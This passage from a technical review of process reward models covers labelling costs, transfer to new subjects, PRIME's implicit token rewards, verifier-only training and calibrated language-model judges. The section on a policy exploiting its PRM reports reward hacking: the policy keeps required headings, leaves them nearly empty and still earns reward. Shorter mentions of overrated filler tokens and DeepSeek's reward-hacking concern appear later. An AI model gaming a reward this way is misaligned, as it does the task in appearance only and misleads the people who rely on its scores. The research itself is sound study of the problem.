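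Filtering had a similar effect in a coding task. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write tests that expose a bug in a given program. In each attempt, the model analysed the bug, designed a test input and predicted the correct output. The team labelled the steps of 55,200 attempts in two ways, once using eight continuations per step and once using a language-model judge. They kept only the 23,100 attempts (42%) for which the two methods agreed on every step.

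If each attempt had three steps and disagreements were independent, a survival rate of 42% would mean the labellers agreed on about 75% of steps. Two labellers with the same shares of positive labels would agree on about 50% of steps by chance. At 75% agreement per step, only 6% of ten-step attempts would survive. Zhang and colleagues required agreement only on the first error, which should remove fewer long solutions.

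Two methods can also agree on a wrong label. When people checked 450 step labels in a separate evaluation set for the coding task, they changed 46 of them, or about 10%.

### New problems in the same subject

How well step labels transfer to new mathematics problems depends on which problems and solutions they cover, as well as on how many there are. The human labels from MATH transferred to olympiad problems better than Monte Carlo labels did, even though there were more than three times as many Monte Carlo samples. Ding and colleagues also got good results from only 7,500 MATH questions by sampling 64 or 128 solutions to each. They found MATH's difficulty and data quality more suitable than those of GSM8K or the larger NuminaMath collection. Using labels from several completers improved results further, which they attribute partly to greater variety.

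To test whether ActPRM's selection of uncertain solutions mattered at scale, Duan and colleagues trained one PRM on 256,000 of the selected solutions and another on 256,000 drawn at random from the whole pool. The PRM trained on selected solutions found errors more accurately throughout training. Its training loss was also higher, so the selected solutions were probably harder for it.

These studies suggest that a developer should choose problems and solutions carefully before buying more labels. However, they don't isolate the effect of problem variety, because they also changed the difficulty, the source of the solutions and the quality of the labels.

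A PRM that scores higher on one test of finding errors may not score higher on another. ActPRM did better than the Qwen team's PRM on ProcessBench, but both scored 65.5 on PRMBench, which uses errors made by altering correct steps. Training the Qwen PRM further on ActPRM's data raised its scores to 76.0 on ProcessBench and 66.7 on PRMBench, so labels collected for one PRM also improved another.

### Subjects outside mathematics

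In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested mathematics PRMs on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with about 150 questions per subject. A language model answered each question 16 times, and the PRM's scores weighted the votes for each answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an unweighted vote.

| Subject | *Math-Shepherd* PRM | Qwen mathematics PRM |
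|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | −0.13 | +0.34 |

The PRMs helped in subjects that involve calculation but hardly at all in most others. One question out of 150 is worth 0.67 points, so most of the changes in the last four rows amount to one question or less.

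Zeng and colleagues then trained an existing mathematics PRM further on all 14 subjects. They collected 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions and had a 70-billion-parameter language model find the first error in each. In law, the resulting model, VersaPRM, improved on the majority vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen PRM.

The team estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels, but this estimate is rough because they checked only 90 solutions by hand. They agreed with the judge on 83% of those it marked as entirely correct and 70% of those it marked as containing an error.

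When the team removed the definitions of good and bad steps and the correct final answer from the judge's instructions, agreement on the first group fell from 83% to 7%. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two removals, but it casts doubt on using such a judge for questions without known answers, where developers most need a reward model.

VersaPRM covers 14 subjects but transferred poorly to tasks that involve searching for information. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, tested it on systems that search Wikipedia before answering. With 128 attempts per question, votes weighted by VersaPRM scored below an unweighted vote on two of three question sets and slightly above it on the third. When VersaPRM or the Qwen mathematics PRM was used to pick a single attempt, results worsened as the number of attempts grew. Kim and colleagues attribute this to attempts whose reasoning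 is plausible but relies on claims absent from the retrieved documents.

A PRM trained for this task did better. On the question set HotpotQA, its weighted vote had a token-level F1 of 59.5, compared with 54.6 for the unweighted vote and 53.9 for VersaPRM. Token-level F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

### Where a correct step is hard to define

Kim and colleagues' labels also show how much the definition of a correct step can vary within one task. QwQ-32B labelled 109,664 steps from 31,728 attempts as good or bad, again with the correct answer in its instructions. Unlike most mathematics PRMs, theirs is also trained on steps after the first error, because a failed search doesn't make the next one wrong. In later tests on one question set, their trained policy found the needed passage after a failed first search on 2,945 questions and answered 52.8% of those correctly.

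To check the labels, the team had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge 500 of the steps by the same criteria. The two models agreed on 81% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, but agreement varied by step type.

| Type of step | Steps checked | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

For reasoning steps, chance would have produced about 50% agreement, so the two models agreed only slightly more often than two labellers who guessed. With only 50 steps, the standard error of κ is about 0.14, so the true κ could be anywhere from zero to 0.4, but it is probably below the value for search steps.

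The labelling criteria are part of the problem. A reasoning step counts as good only if it extracts something useful from the documents or identifies a specific gap in the evidence, and as bad if it merely repeats earlier reasoning. Two careful readers can agree that a sentence is true but disagree about whether it adds anything. Judging a final answer is easier, particularly when the labeller knows the correct one.

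The earlier formula for annotator disagreement, 1/(2a − 1), implies that a developer would need about 1.2 times as many labels for final answers, 1.8 times as many for searches and 8.3 times as many for reasoning steps as with perfect labellers. These estimates assume every step has a right label. If the labellers disagree because the criteria are vague, more labels won't help, and the developer has to write better definitions.

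The disagreement probably did this PRM little harm, because separate reasoning steps made up only 0.5% of its training labels. It would matter much more in subjects like law or philosophy, where solutions may consist almost entirely of such steps. Mathematics also consists mostly of reasoning, but a labeller can often check a step by redoing the calculation.

### When the policy learns to exploit the PRM

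Gan and colleagues tested whether a PRM stays useful when the policy trains against it. Their PRM judged steps with 77% accuracy on human-corrected labels. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning and measured how often its tests both exposed the bug and gave the correct output. The success rate was 25.2% with outcome rewards alone. Adding the PRM's scores to every attempt lowered it to 23.3%.

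In one example, the policy kept the required section headings and wrote almost nothing under them. The PRM had learned from meaningful attempts, so its scores for nearly empty ones were unreliable, and the policy could earn reward without doing the task. Adding the PRM's scores only when a test succeeded raised the rate to 27.7%.

These differences amount to only 8 and 11 of the 437 evaluation tasks, so they may partly be due to chance. Still, the empty sections are a clear case of labels failing to transfer to a new policy within the same subject. The solution requires a program that can verify success, so it doesn't work for tasks where the PRM is the only source of reward.

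### How many labels a new domain needs

The three projects outside mathematics give a rough idea of how many labels a new domain requires.

| Task | Attempts labelled | Source of labels | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 college subjects | 84,098, or about 6,000 per subject | Language-model judge | About 75% of solutions correctly labelled |
| Answering questions by search | 31,728 | Language-model judge | 81% agreement with another model |
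| Tests that expose bugs | 55,200, of which 23,100 remained | Monte Carlo and judge | People changed 10% of a separate set |

Each project paid for a new set of labels, but even human labels for one domain may be affordable. At 10 seconds per step, people would need about 305 hours to produce the 109,664 labels for search tasks, which would cost $4,600 at $15 an hour. They would probably need more than 10 seconds per step if they had to read the retrieved documents. At a minute per step and $50 an hour, the labels would cost about $91,000. Experts in law or medicine may charge more, and quality checks would add to the total.

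Labeling with a judge takes little enough compute to repeat as the policy changes. Suppose a developer labels 84,098 solutions across 14 subjects, then labels the same number again in each of four updates, for a total of about 420,000. If the judge generates 1,920 tokens per solution, as QwQ-32B did for mathematics, it would generate about 0.8 billion tokens in total, less than the 1.2 billion used to label ActPRM's mathematics data. This estimate assumes that every subject has questions with known answers.

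## Replacing the separately trained reward model

Developers can avoid buying step labels for a new domain if a verifier can check its final answers. PRIME derives step rewards from the verifier's grades, which developers already need to train the policy. Some developers instead use the verifier alone, or have a general language model judge the answers. These methods remove most of the labelling cost, but each either adds computing time or works only for some tasks.

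### Step rewards from outcome labels

An *implicit reward model* is a language model whose reward comes from comparing its probabilities with those of a reference model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that developers can train such a model on outcome labels and then use it as a PRM. The reward for a whole answer y is

r(y) = β · log(π_φ(y) / π_ref(y))

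where π_φ is the reward model, π_ref is the reference model and β is a constant that sets the scale, 0.05 in these experiments. If o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training loss is

loss = −[o · log σ(r(y)) + (1 − o) · log(1 − σ(r(y)))]

This is the usual loss for a correctness model, and only the formula for r is different. Since token probabilities multiply, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token:

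r(y) = Σ β · log(π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t))

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it. Each term is the reward for its token.

Suppose a solution to 3(x − 2) = 12 has reached "3x −". The reference model gives the correct next token, 6, a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one, 2, a probability of 0.4. The trained reward model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The correct token's reward is then 0.05 × log(0.9/0.6) ≈ 0.02 and the wrong one's is 0.05 × log(0.1/0.4) ≈ −0.07, although nobody has labelled either token.

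These token rewards have a useful interpretation. Let q_t be the sum of the first t of them. Then

q_t = β · log E[e^(r(y)/β)]

where the expectation is over the ways the reference model might continue the answer after token t. To see why, note that e^(r(y)/β) equals π_φ(y)/π_ref(y). Averaging this ratio over the reference model's continuations cancels π_ref for the rest of the answer and leaves π_φ's probabilities for all continuations, which add up to 1. Only the ratio for the first t tokens remains, and β times its logarithm is q_t. So q_t is a kind of average of the rewards still within reach, and each token's reward is the change in that average.

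Yuan and colleagues prove that q_t always lies between the mean and the maximum of those rewards. Soft Monte Carlo labels estimate the mean and hard labels estimate the maximum. They argue that q_t may be more accurate than either, because hard labels tend to be too high and soft labels too low. With a small β, however, q_t is close to the maximum. If one continuation in eight has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the mean is 0.125, but q_t is 0.90 for β = 0.05. If seven in eight have a reward of 1, q_t is 0.99.

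The formula for q_t also holds for any two language models, even ones not trained on outcomes. It shows that the token rewards are consistent with the model's own reward for whole answers, but that reward may be wrong.

Yuan and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 33,000 mathematics prompts and trained several PRMs on them. Each PRM then chose among 4, 16 or 64 answers that three other models had given to MATH problems. Implicit PRMs averaged 50.4% accuracy with the DPO loss and 48.4% with the cross-entropy loss above. An explicit PRM trained on Monte Carlo step labels for the same answers averaged 47.8% and took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version, including data collection. Adding those step labels to the DPO version didn't improve it.

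The test measured only how well the token rewards selected among finished answers, so it is weak evidence that they can locate errors. Other methods also do not need step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* lists FreePRM, which estimates each step's label from whether the final answer is correct, and SP-PRM, which transfers knowledge from an outcome reward model to a process reward model.

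### How PRIME trains the policy and the reward model together

In PRIME, the policy, the implicit PRM and the reference model all begin as copies of the same language model. Cui and colleagues then repeat the following steps:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts.
2. The verifier grades every answer.
3. A filter removes prompts that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
4. The PRM and the reference model read the remaining answers, and their log-ratios give the token rewards.
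5. The PRM trains on the same answers, with the verifier's grades as labels.
6. The algorithm combines the token rewards with the grades and updates the policy.

The policy update uses token rewards calculated before the PRM's latest training. Recalculating them after that training made the PRM more accurate but hardly changed the policy's progress.

The update for a token depends on its advantage, which says how strongly to raise or lower its probability. For token t, the advantage is

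A_t = Σ γ^(s−t) · (reward of token s − average token reward in the other answers) + (grade − average grade of the other answers)

The sum runs from token t to the end of the answer, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose γ = 1 and the last three tokens of a correct answer have rewards of 0.02, −0.07 and 0.01 after subtracting the average. The sums starting at each token are −0.04, −0.06 and 0.01. If two of the four answers to the prompt are correct, the grade adds 0.67 to each sum, so the advantages are 0.63, 0.61 and 0.68. The algorithm reinforces the whole answer, but of these three tokens it reinforces the second, which has the lowest reward, the least.

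Summing token rewards can also sum the PRM's errors. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes PURE, a rival method whose developers object to such sums because a policy can exploit steps that the PRM overrates. If a PRM overrates 100 filler tokens by 0.01 each, the first token's advantage rises by 1, as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Subtracting the other answers' average reward removes this gain only if those answers contain similar filler.

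Cui and colleagues also interpret PRIME as potential-based reward shaping, a way of adding intermediate rewards that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. But the best policy is only guaranteed to stay the same if the added rewards have the same total for every complete answer to a prompt. In PRIME, they add up to r(y), which differs between answers. If the PRM scores one correct answer higher than another, training can favour that answer, even though the verifier grades them equally.

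### What the token rewards add to the verifier's grades

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 240 steps with four reinforcement-learning algorithms, with and without PRIME's token rewards. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. The starting model scored 28.8.

| Algorithm | Verifier only | With PRIME | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 | 4.1 |
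| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 | 1.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 | 1.7 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 | 3.6 |

With RLOO, the algorithm in the team's main experiments, the verifier alone produced about two thirds of the total improvement. The smaller gains in the table are less certain because one of the seven benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the overall average by about half a point.

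PRIME's larger benefit was speed. It reached the verifier-only run's training reward in 40% of the steps, or about 18 hours instead of 35 at the measured time per step. The advantage also persisted with more compute, at 3.7% after 800 steps and about 4.4% with 16 answers per prompt.

There is less evidence from other teams. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents, with one reward per action instead of one per token. Its PRM trains on pairs of attempts at the same task and uses the previous version of the policy as the reference. PRIME, one of the paper's baselines, scored 81.5 ± 1.8 and 91.3 ± 0.6 on two measures. The small margins suggest that the method runs reliably for another team, but the test isn't a replication of PRIME's gains in mathematics.

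According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, PRIME works only for tasks with binary outcomes. This restriction seems too strict, because PRIME's coding runs used the fraction of tests passed as the reward, and the cross-entropy loss accepts any label between 0 and 1. A reward outside that range would need rescaling or a different loss.

### Why the PRM without extra training did best

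If PRIME's PRM needs no training before reinforcement learning, the developer saves an entire stage of data collection. Cui and colleagues tested this by running PRIME with three PRMs:

- a copy of the policy's starting model, updated during training
- EurusPRM, which had trained on 500,000 extra answers from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, also updated during training
- the same EurusPRM, kept fixed.

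The untrained copy led to the best policy and the fixed EurusPRM to the worst. The fixed model was highly accurate at first at telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones, but gradually became less accurate. Both updated PRMs became more accurate. The two EurusPRM runs differed only in the updates, so they are good evidence that updating helps. The accuracy test scored whole answers, so it doesn't show whether the token rewards became more accurate.

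Surprisingly, 500,000 extra training examples did harm. Cui and colleagues conjecture that starting the policy and the PRM from the same model greatly reduces distribution shift, because the PRM then trains only on the policy's own rollouts.

A shared starting model can't be the reason, however, because EurusPRM also began as a copy of the policy's starting model before its extra training. A separate experiment in the same paper supports this. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PRMs of three sizes, and the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were 32.0 with 3 billion parameters, 32.6 with 7 billion and 31.8 with 14 billion. The smallest and largest PRMs can't have had the same initial weights as the policy, yet the policy scored almost as well with them. All three PRMs came from the Qwen2.5 family, so the experiment doesn't show whether a PRM from another family would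 work.

Training only on the policy's rollouts is a more plausible explanation. The verifier grades 1,024 new answers at every step, or about 246,000 in 240 steps. Even if the filter removes many of them, the PRM soon has a large set of labels that match the current policy. In the earlier experiments with mixed data, some outside answers helped because labels were scarce and the reward model had to work on later versions of the policy. This is less necessary for a PRM that gets new labels from the verifier at every step.

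This explains why EurusPRM's extra training was unnecessary, but not why it made the policy worse. The untrained copy may work better because its probabilities start out the same as the reference model's, so every token's reward is zero at first. The policy initially learns from the verifier alone, and the token rewards gain influence only as the PRM learns. EurusPRM's token rewards affect the policy from the first step, and they may be poor even if its scores for whole answers are accurate. Pretraining a PRM on 500,000 of the policy's own answers would help to separate this explanation from the effect of training on other models' answers.

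### What PRIME still costs

With PRIME, the developer does not pay for step labels but still has to train and run a reward model. Each training step took 680.3 seconds with PRIME, 28% longer than the 530.7 seconds with the verifier alone, although the paper's text gives 24%. Over the 592 steps of the main run, this adds about 25 hours on eight GPUs. For a model that writes long reasoning, Cui and colleagues put the extra time at about 18%, because generating the answers takes up more of each step.

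Sampling continuations to judge each step takes far longer. The PRIME paper compared its method with VinePPO, which does this during training, by training a 1.1-billion-parameter model for 96 steps with each. VinePPO took 13.94 hours and PRIME took 1.22. Their final accuracies on MATH problems were similar, at 18.4% and 18.8%.

PRIME also trains a second model, the PRM, and needs a source of reference probabilities. The team's software moves idle models out of GPU memory, so the PRM doesn't require more GPU memory. A developer can also avoid storing the original model by using the policy's latest probabilities as the reference, which gave similar training rewards.

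The developer can't save more by using one model as both policy and PRM. When Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as an implicit PRM, its accuracy at solving MATH problems fell from 45.2% to 28.6% with the cross-entropy loss and to 25.8% with the DPO loss. Only one of the four losses they tried improved the model's problem-solving, and that loss produced the worst PRM.

According to Cui and colleagues, Alibaba used 618,000 in-house examples to train a 72-billion-parameter reward model for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, while PRIME used no such data. Both models started from the same base model, and PRIME's final policy averaged 48.9 on five mathematics benchmarks, against 43.8 for Alibaba's. The two projects also used different instruction data and numbers of rollouts, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the saving in reward data. Still, PRIME's result shows that a strong mathematics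 model doesn't require a large set of reward-model labels when answer keys are available.

The verifier is PRIME's most important requirement. Without one, people would have to grade 606,208 answers over the 592 steps, which would cost about $455,000 at $0.75 per answer. At a minute per answer, grading one step's rollouts would take 17 hours of work. Cui and colleagues note that an outcome reward model can replace the verifier, but then the developer again needs a separately trained reward model.

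### Training with a verifier alone

The cheapest alternative to a learned reward is to use only the verifier's grades, as DeepSeek did when training R1 to reason. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for this part of the training because of reward hacking and cost. DeepSeek also rejected process reward models (PRMs), for reasons that Cui and colleagues describe as similar to their own.

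The fixed EurusPRM lost accuracy, which supports DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking. Comparing answers exactly with an answer key leaves a policy much less to exploit. PRIME's results weaken the cost argument, at least for tasks with verifiers. Its PRM needed no step labels, and its 28% overhead was smaller than the reduction in training steps. However, Cui and colleagues trained models no larger than 32 billion parameters, so their results don't establish that PRIME would have helped at R1's scale.

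Verifier-only training wastes many rollouts. In one run in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and in 57% of these groups the answers were all right or all wrong. An answer key provides no training signal for such groups. Before training, the policy failed all eight attempts on 823 of the 5,584 problems. A process reward model could give partial credit on those problems, but PRIME makes little use of this because its filter keeps only prompts of medium difficulty.

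DeepSeek and other laboratories still use some learned rewards, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* summarises several of their technical reports. In DeepSeek-V4 (2026), the policy itself writes judgements according to a rubric, replacing reward models that output a single number. Kimi K2 (2025) critiques its own answers in pairs. Kimi K3 (2026) uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks the answers in a tournament. Like generative PRMs, these systems shift much of the cost from labelling to scoring. A policy that judges itself may also miss its own mistakes.

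### Language-model judges as rewards

A judge can use less compute if it doesn't have to generate text. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, by researchers at the company FuturixAI, tests a judge with about 26 billion parameters that takes a problem and an answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. The judge is not given the answer key. The researchers present the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and average the two results to reduce position bias.

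They then calibrate the probability, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are in fact correct. If p is the judge's average probability, the reward is

r = σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

The researchers fitted a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept both values fixed. With these values, a raw probability of 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.71. Fitting them takes far fewer labels than training an ordinary reward model, but the judge had already been trained extensively, including some training for general decision-making.

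The team trained the 1.7-billion-parameter policy several times, changing only the reward between runs. The table shows the policy's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, after 100 steps on the full training set or 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed.

| Reward | Full training set | Hard problems only |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | Not tested |
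| Same base model, without decision training | 75.5% | Not tested |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Answer key plus the judge's partial credit | Not tested | 75.7% |

On the full training set, the judge worked as well as the answer key. The random reward had almost no effect, which is an important control because Qwen models sometimes improve even when the reward carries no information. The judge's advantage over the same base model without decision training was too small to be statistically reliable, but its probabilities were better calibrated on the policy's answers. The average gap between its confidence and the true accuracy was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the base model.

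For the hard problems, the judge's reward combined its estimate that the answer was correct with partial credit for the steps before the first error. Its estimates became overconfident, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, so the policy got a much weaker signal than it would have from an answer key, which gives 1 and 0. The researchers suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled hard answers but had not tested this in training.

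Partial credit seemed to reflect real errors. In a test on 800 failed answers, the policy tried again from just before and just after the step that the judge had marked as the first error. It succeeded in 13.3% of attempts from before the step and 6.9% from after it. There was no such difference for randomly chosen steps. Even so, adding partial credit to the answer key improved accuracy by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

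Scoring ran on a separate GPU and took 146 of the 340 seconds in each training step. When the judge scored both correctness and steps for every hard-problem answer, a training step took 13.5 minutes, compared with about four minutes using the answer key alone. These relative overheads are larger than PRIME's, partly because the judge had 15 times as many parameters as the policy.

That difference in size also limits the conclusions, since the weak policy may simply have been learning from a stronger judge. Each result comes from one training run, and the company that built the judge carried out the experiment. All the training problems were in mathematics and had definite answers. On a separate coding test, only 74% of the answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were correct, perhaps because it can't run the code. The experiment shows that a judge can replace an answer key in mathematics,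 but it didn't test training on open-ended writing or advice.

### The case for an explicit reward model

An explicit reward model is most useful for tasks that depend on human preferences and have no verifier. Once trained on a set of human-labelled comparisons, it can score any number of rollouts. At $0.75 each, 40,000 comparisons cost $30,000, compared with $455,000 for grading every answer in a PRIME-sized run. The model may need updates as the policy changes, but the developer can collect new labels in batches or reduce the need for them with methods such as SAVE and R2M.

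Explicit reward models can also predict preferences better than a larger general judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model picked the better answer 95.1% of the time on RM-Bench and 89.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 89.1% and 85.2% for the calibrated judge. The judge was better at recognising correct answers on another test, with an AUROC of 0.809 against 0.708. The Skywork model was trained on 26 million preference pairs, so its advantage on the preference benchmarks reflects the size of its data set as well as its design.

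There is also evidence that training an explicit reward model and using it for reinforcement learning gets more out of a fixed set of labels than fitting the policy to them directly. However, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) starts by proving that the two methods give the same result if reward models and policies can represent the same reward functions and training finds the best solution in each case. The reward model can't add information that wasn't in the labels.

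In practice, the reward model helped. The researchers used the DPO loss to train all the policies to summarise Reddit posts. Offline policies learned directly from human preference pairs. For the online policies, an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs ranked 25 new answers to each prompt, and the policies learned from the best and worst. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones, averaged over three runs.

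| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not tested |
| Online, from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online, from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The researchers' preferred explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. A reward model can learn the simpler task from relatively few labels, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. This could be true even when the reward model is as large as the policy, because the explanation depends on the complexity of the rule the reward model learns. The experiments cover one short task with an automatic judge, and the researchers acknowledge that other factors may contribute.

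If the explanation is right, implicit reward models have a disadvantage because their rewards are log-probabilities of text, so they have to learn something as complex as a policy. This matters less for PRIME, where a verifier keeps supplying new labels, than it does when the developer has only a fixed set of human preferences.

Implicit rewards may also transfer poorly to new wordings, because a language model's probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the reference model writes "x = 6" 40% of the time, "the solution is 6" 20% and "x = 14/3" 40%. The labels cover only the first and last answers. After training, the implicit reward model gives the three answers probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%. The second answer is correct, but its probability has fallen, so its reward is 0.05 × log(0.15/0.20) = −0.014. An explicit reward model can give both correct answers a high score, since raising one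 score doesn't require lowering another. PRIME reduces the problem by training on the wordings the policy currently uses.

Yuan and colleagues' results on this point are mixed. They trained their PRMs on answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and tested them partly on answers from a 70-billion-parameter one. With the cross-entropy loss that PRIME later used, the implicit PRM's accuracy fell from 70.6% when choosing among four answers to 67.2% when choosing among 64, so it gave high scores to some wrong answers in the larger sets. The explicit PRM stayed almost level, at 68.6% and 68.8%. An implicit PRM with the DPO loss did better than both, at 71.8% and 72.2%, which suggests that the choice of loss can matter as much as whether the reward model is explicit.

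Explicit PRMs may also become cheaper to train. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that most of them depend on precise step labels, which are still hard to obtain, and that developers should judge a PRM by the policy it produces. Its method, PRISM, trains the PRM to contrast better steps with worse ones instead of matching an exact score for each. It also creates hard negative examples without new human labels and considers problem difficulty when ordering the training.
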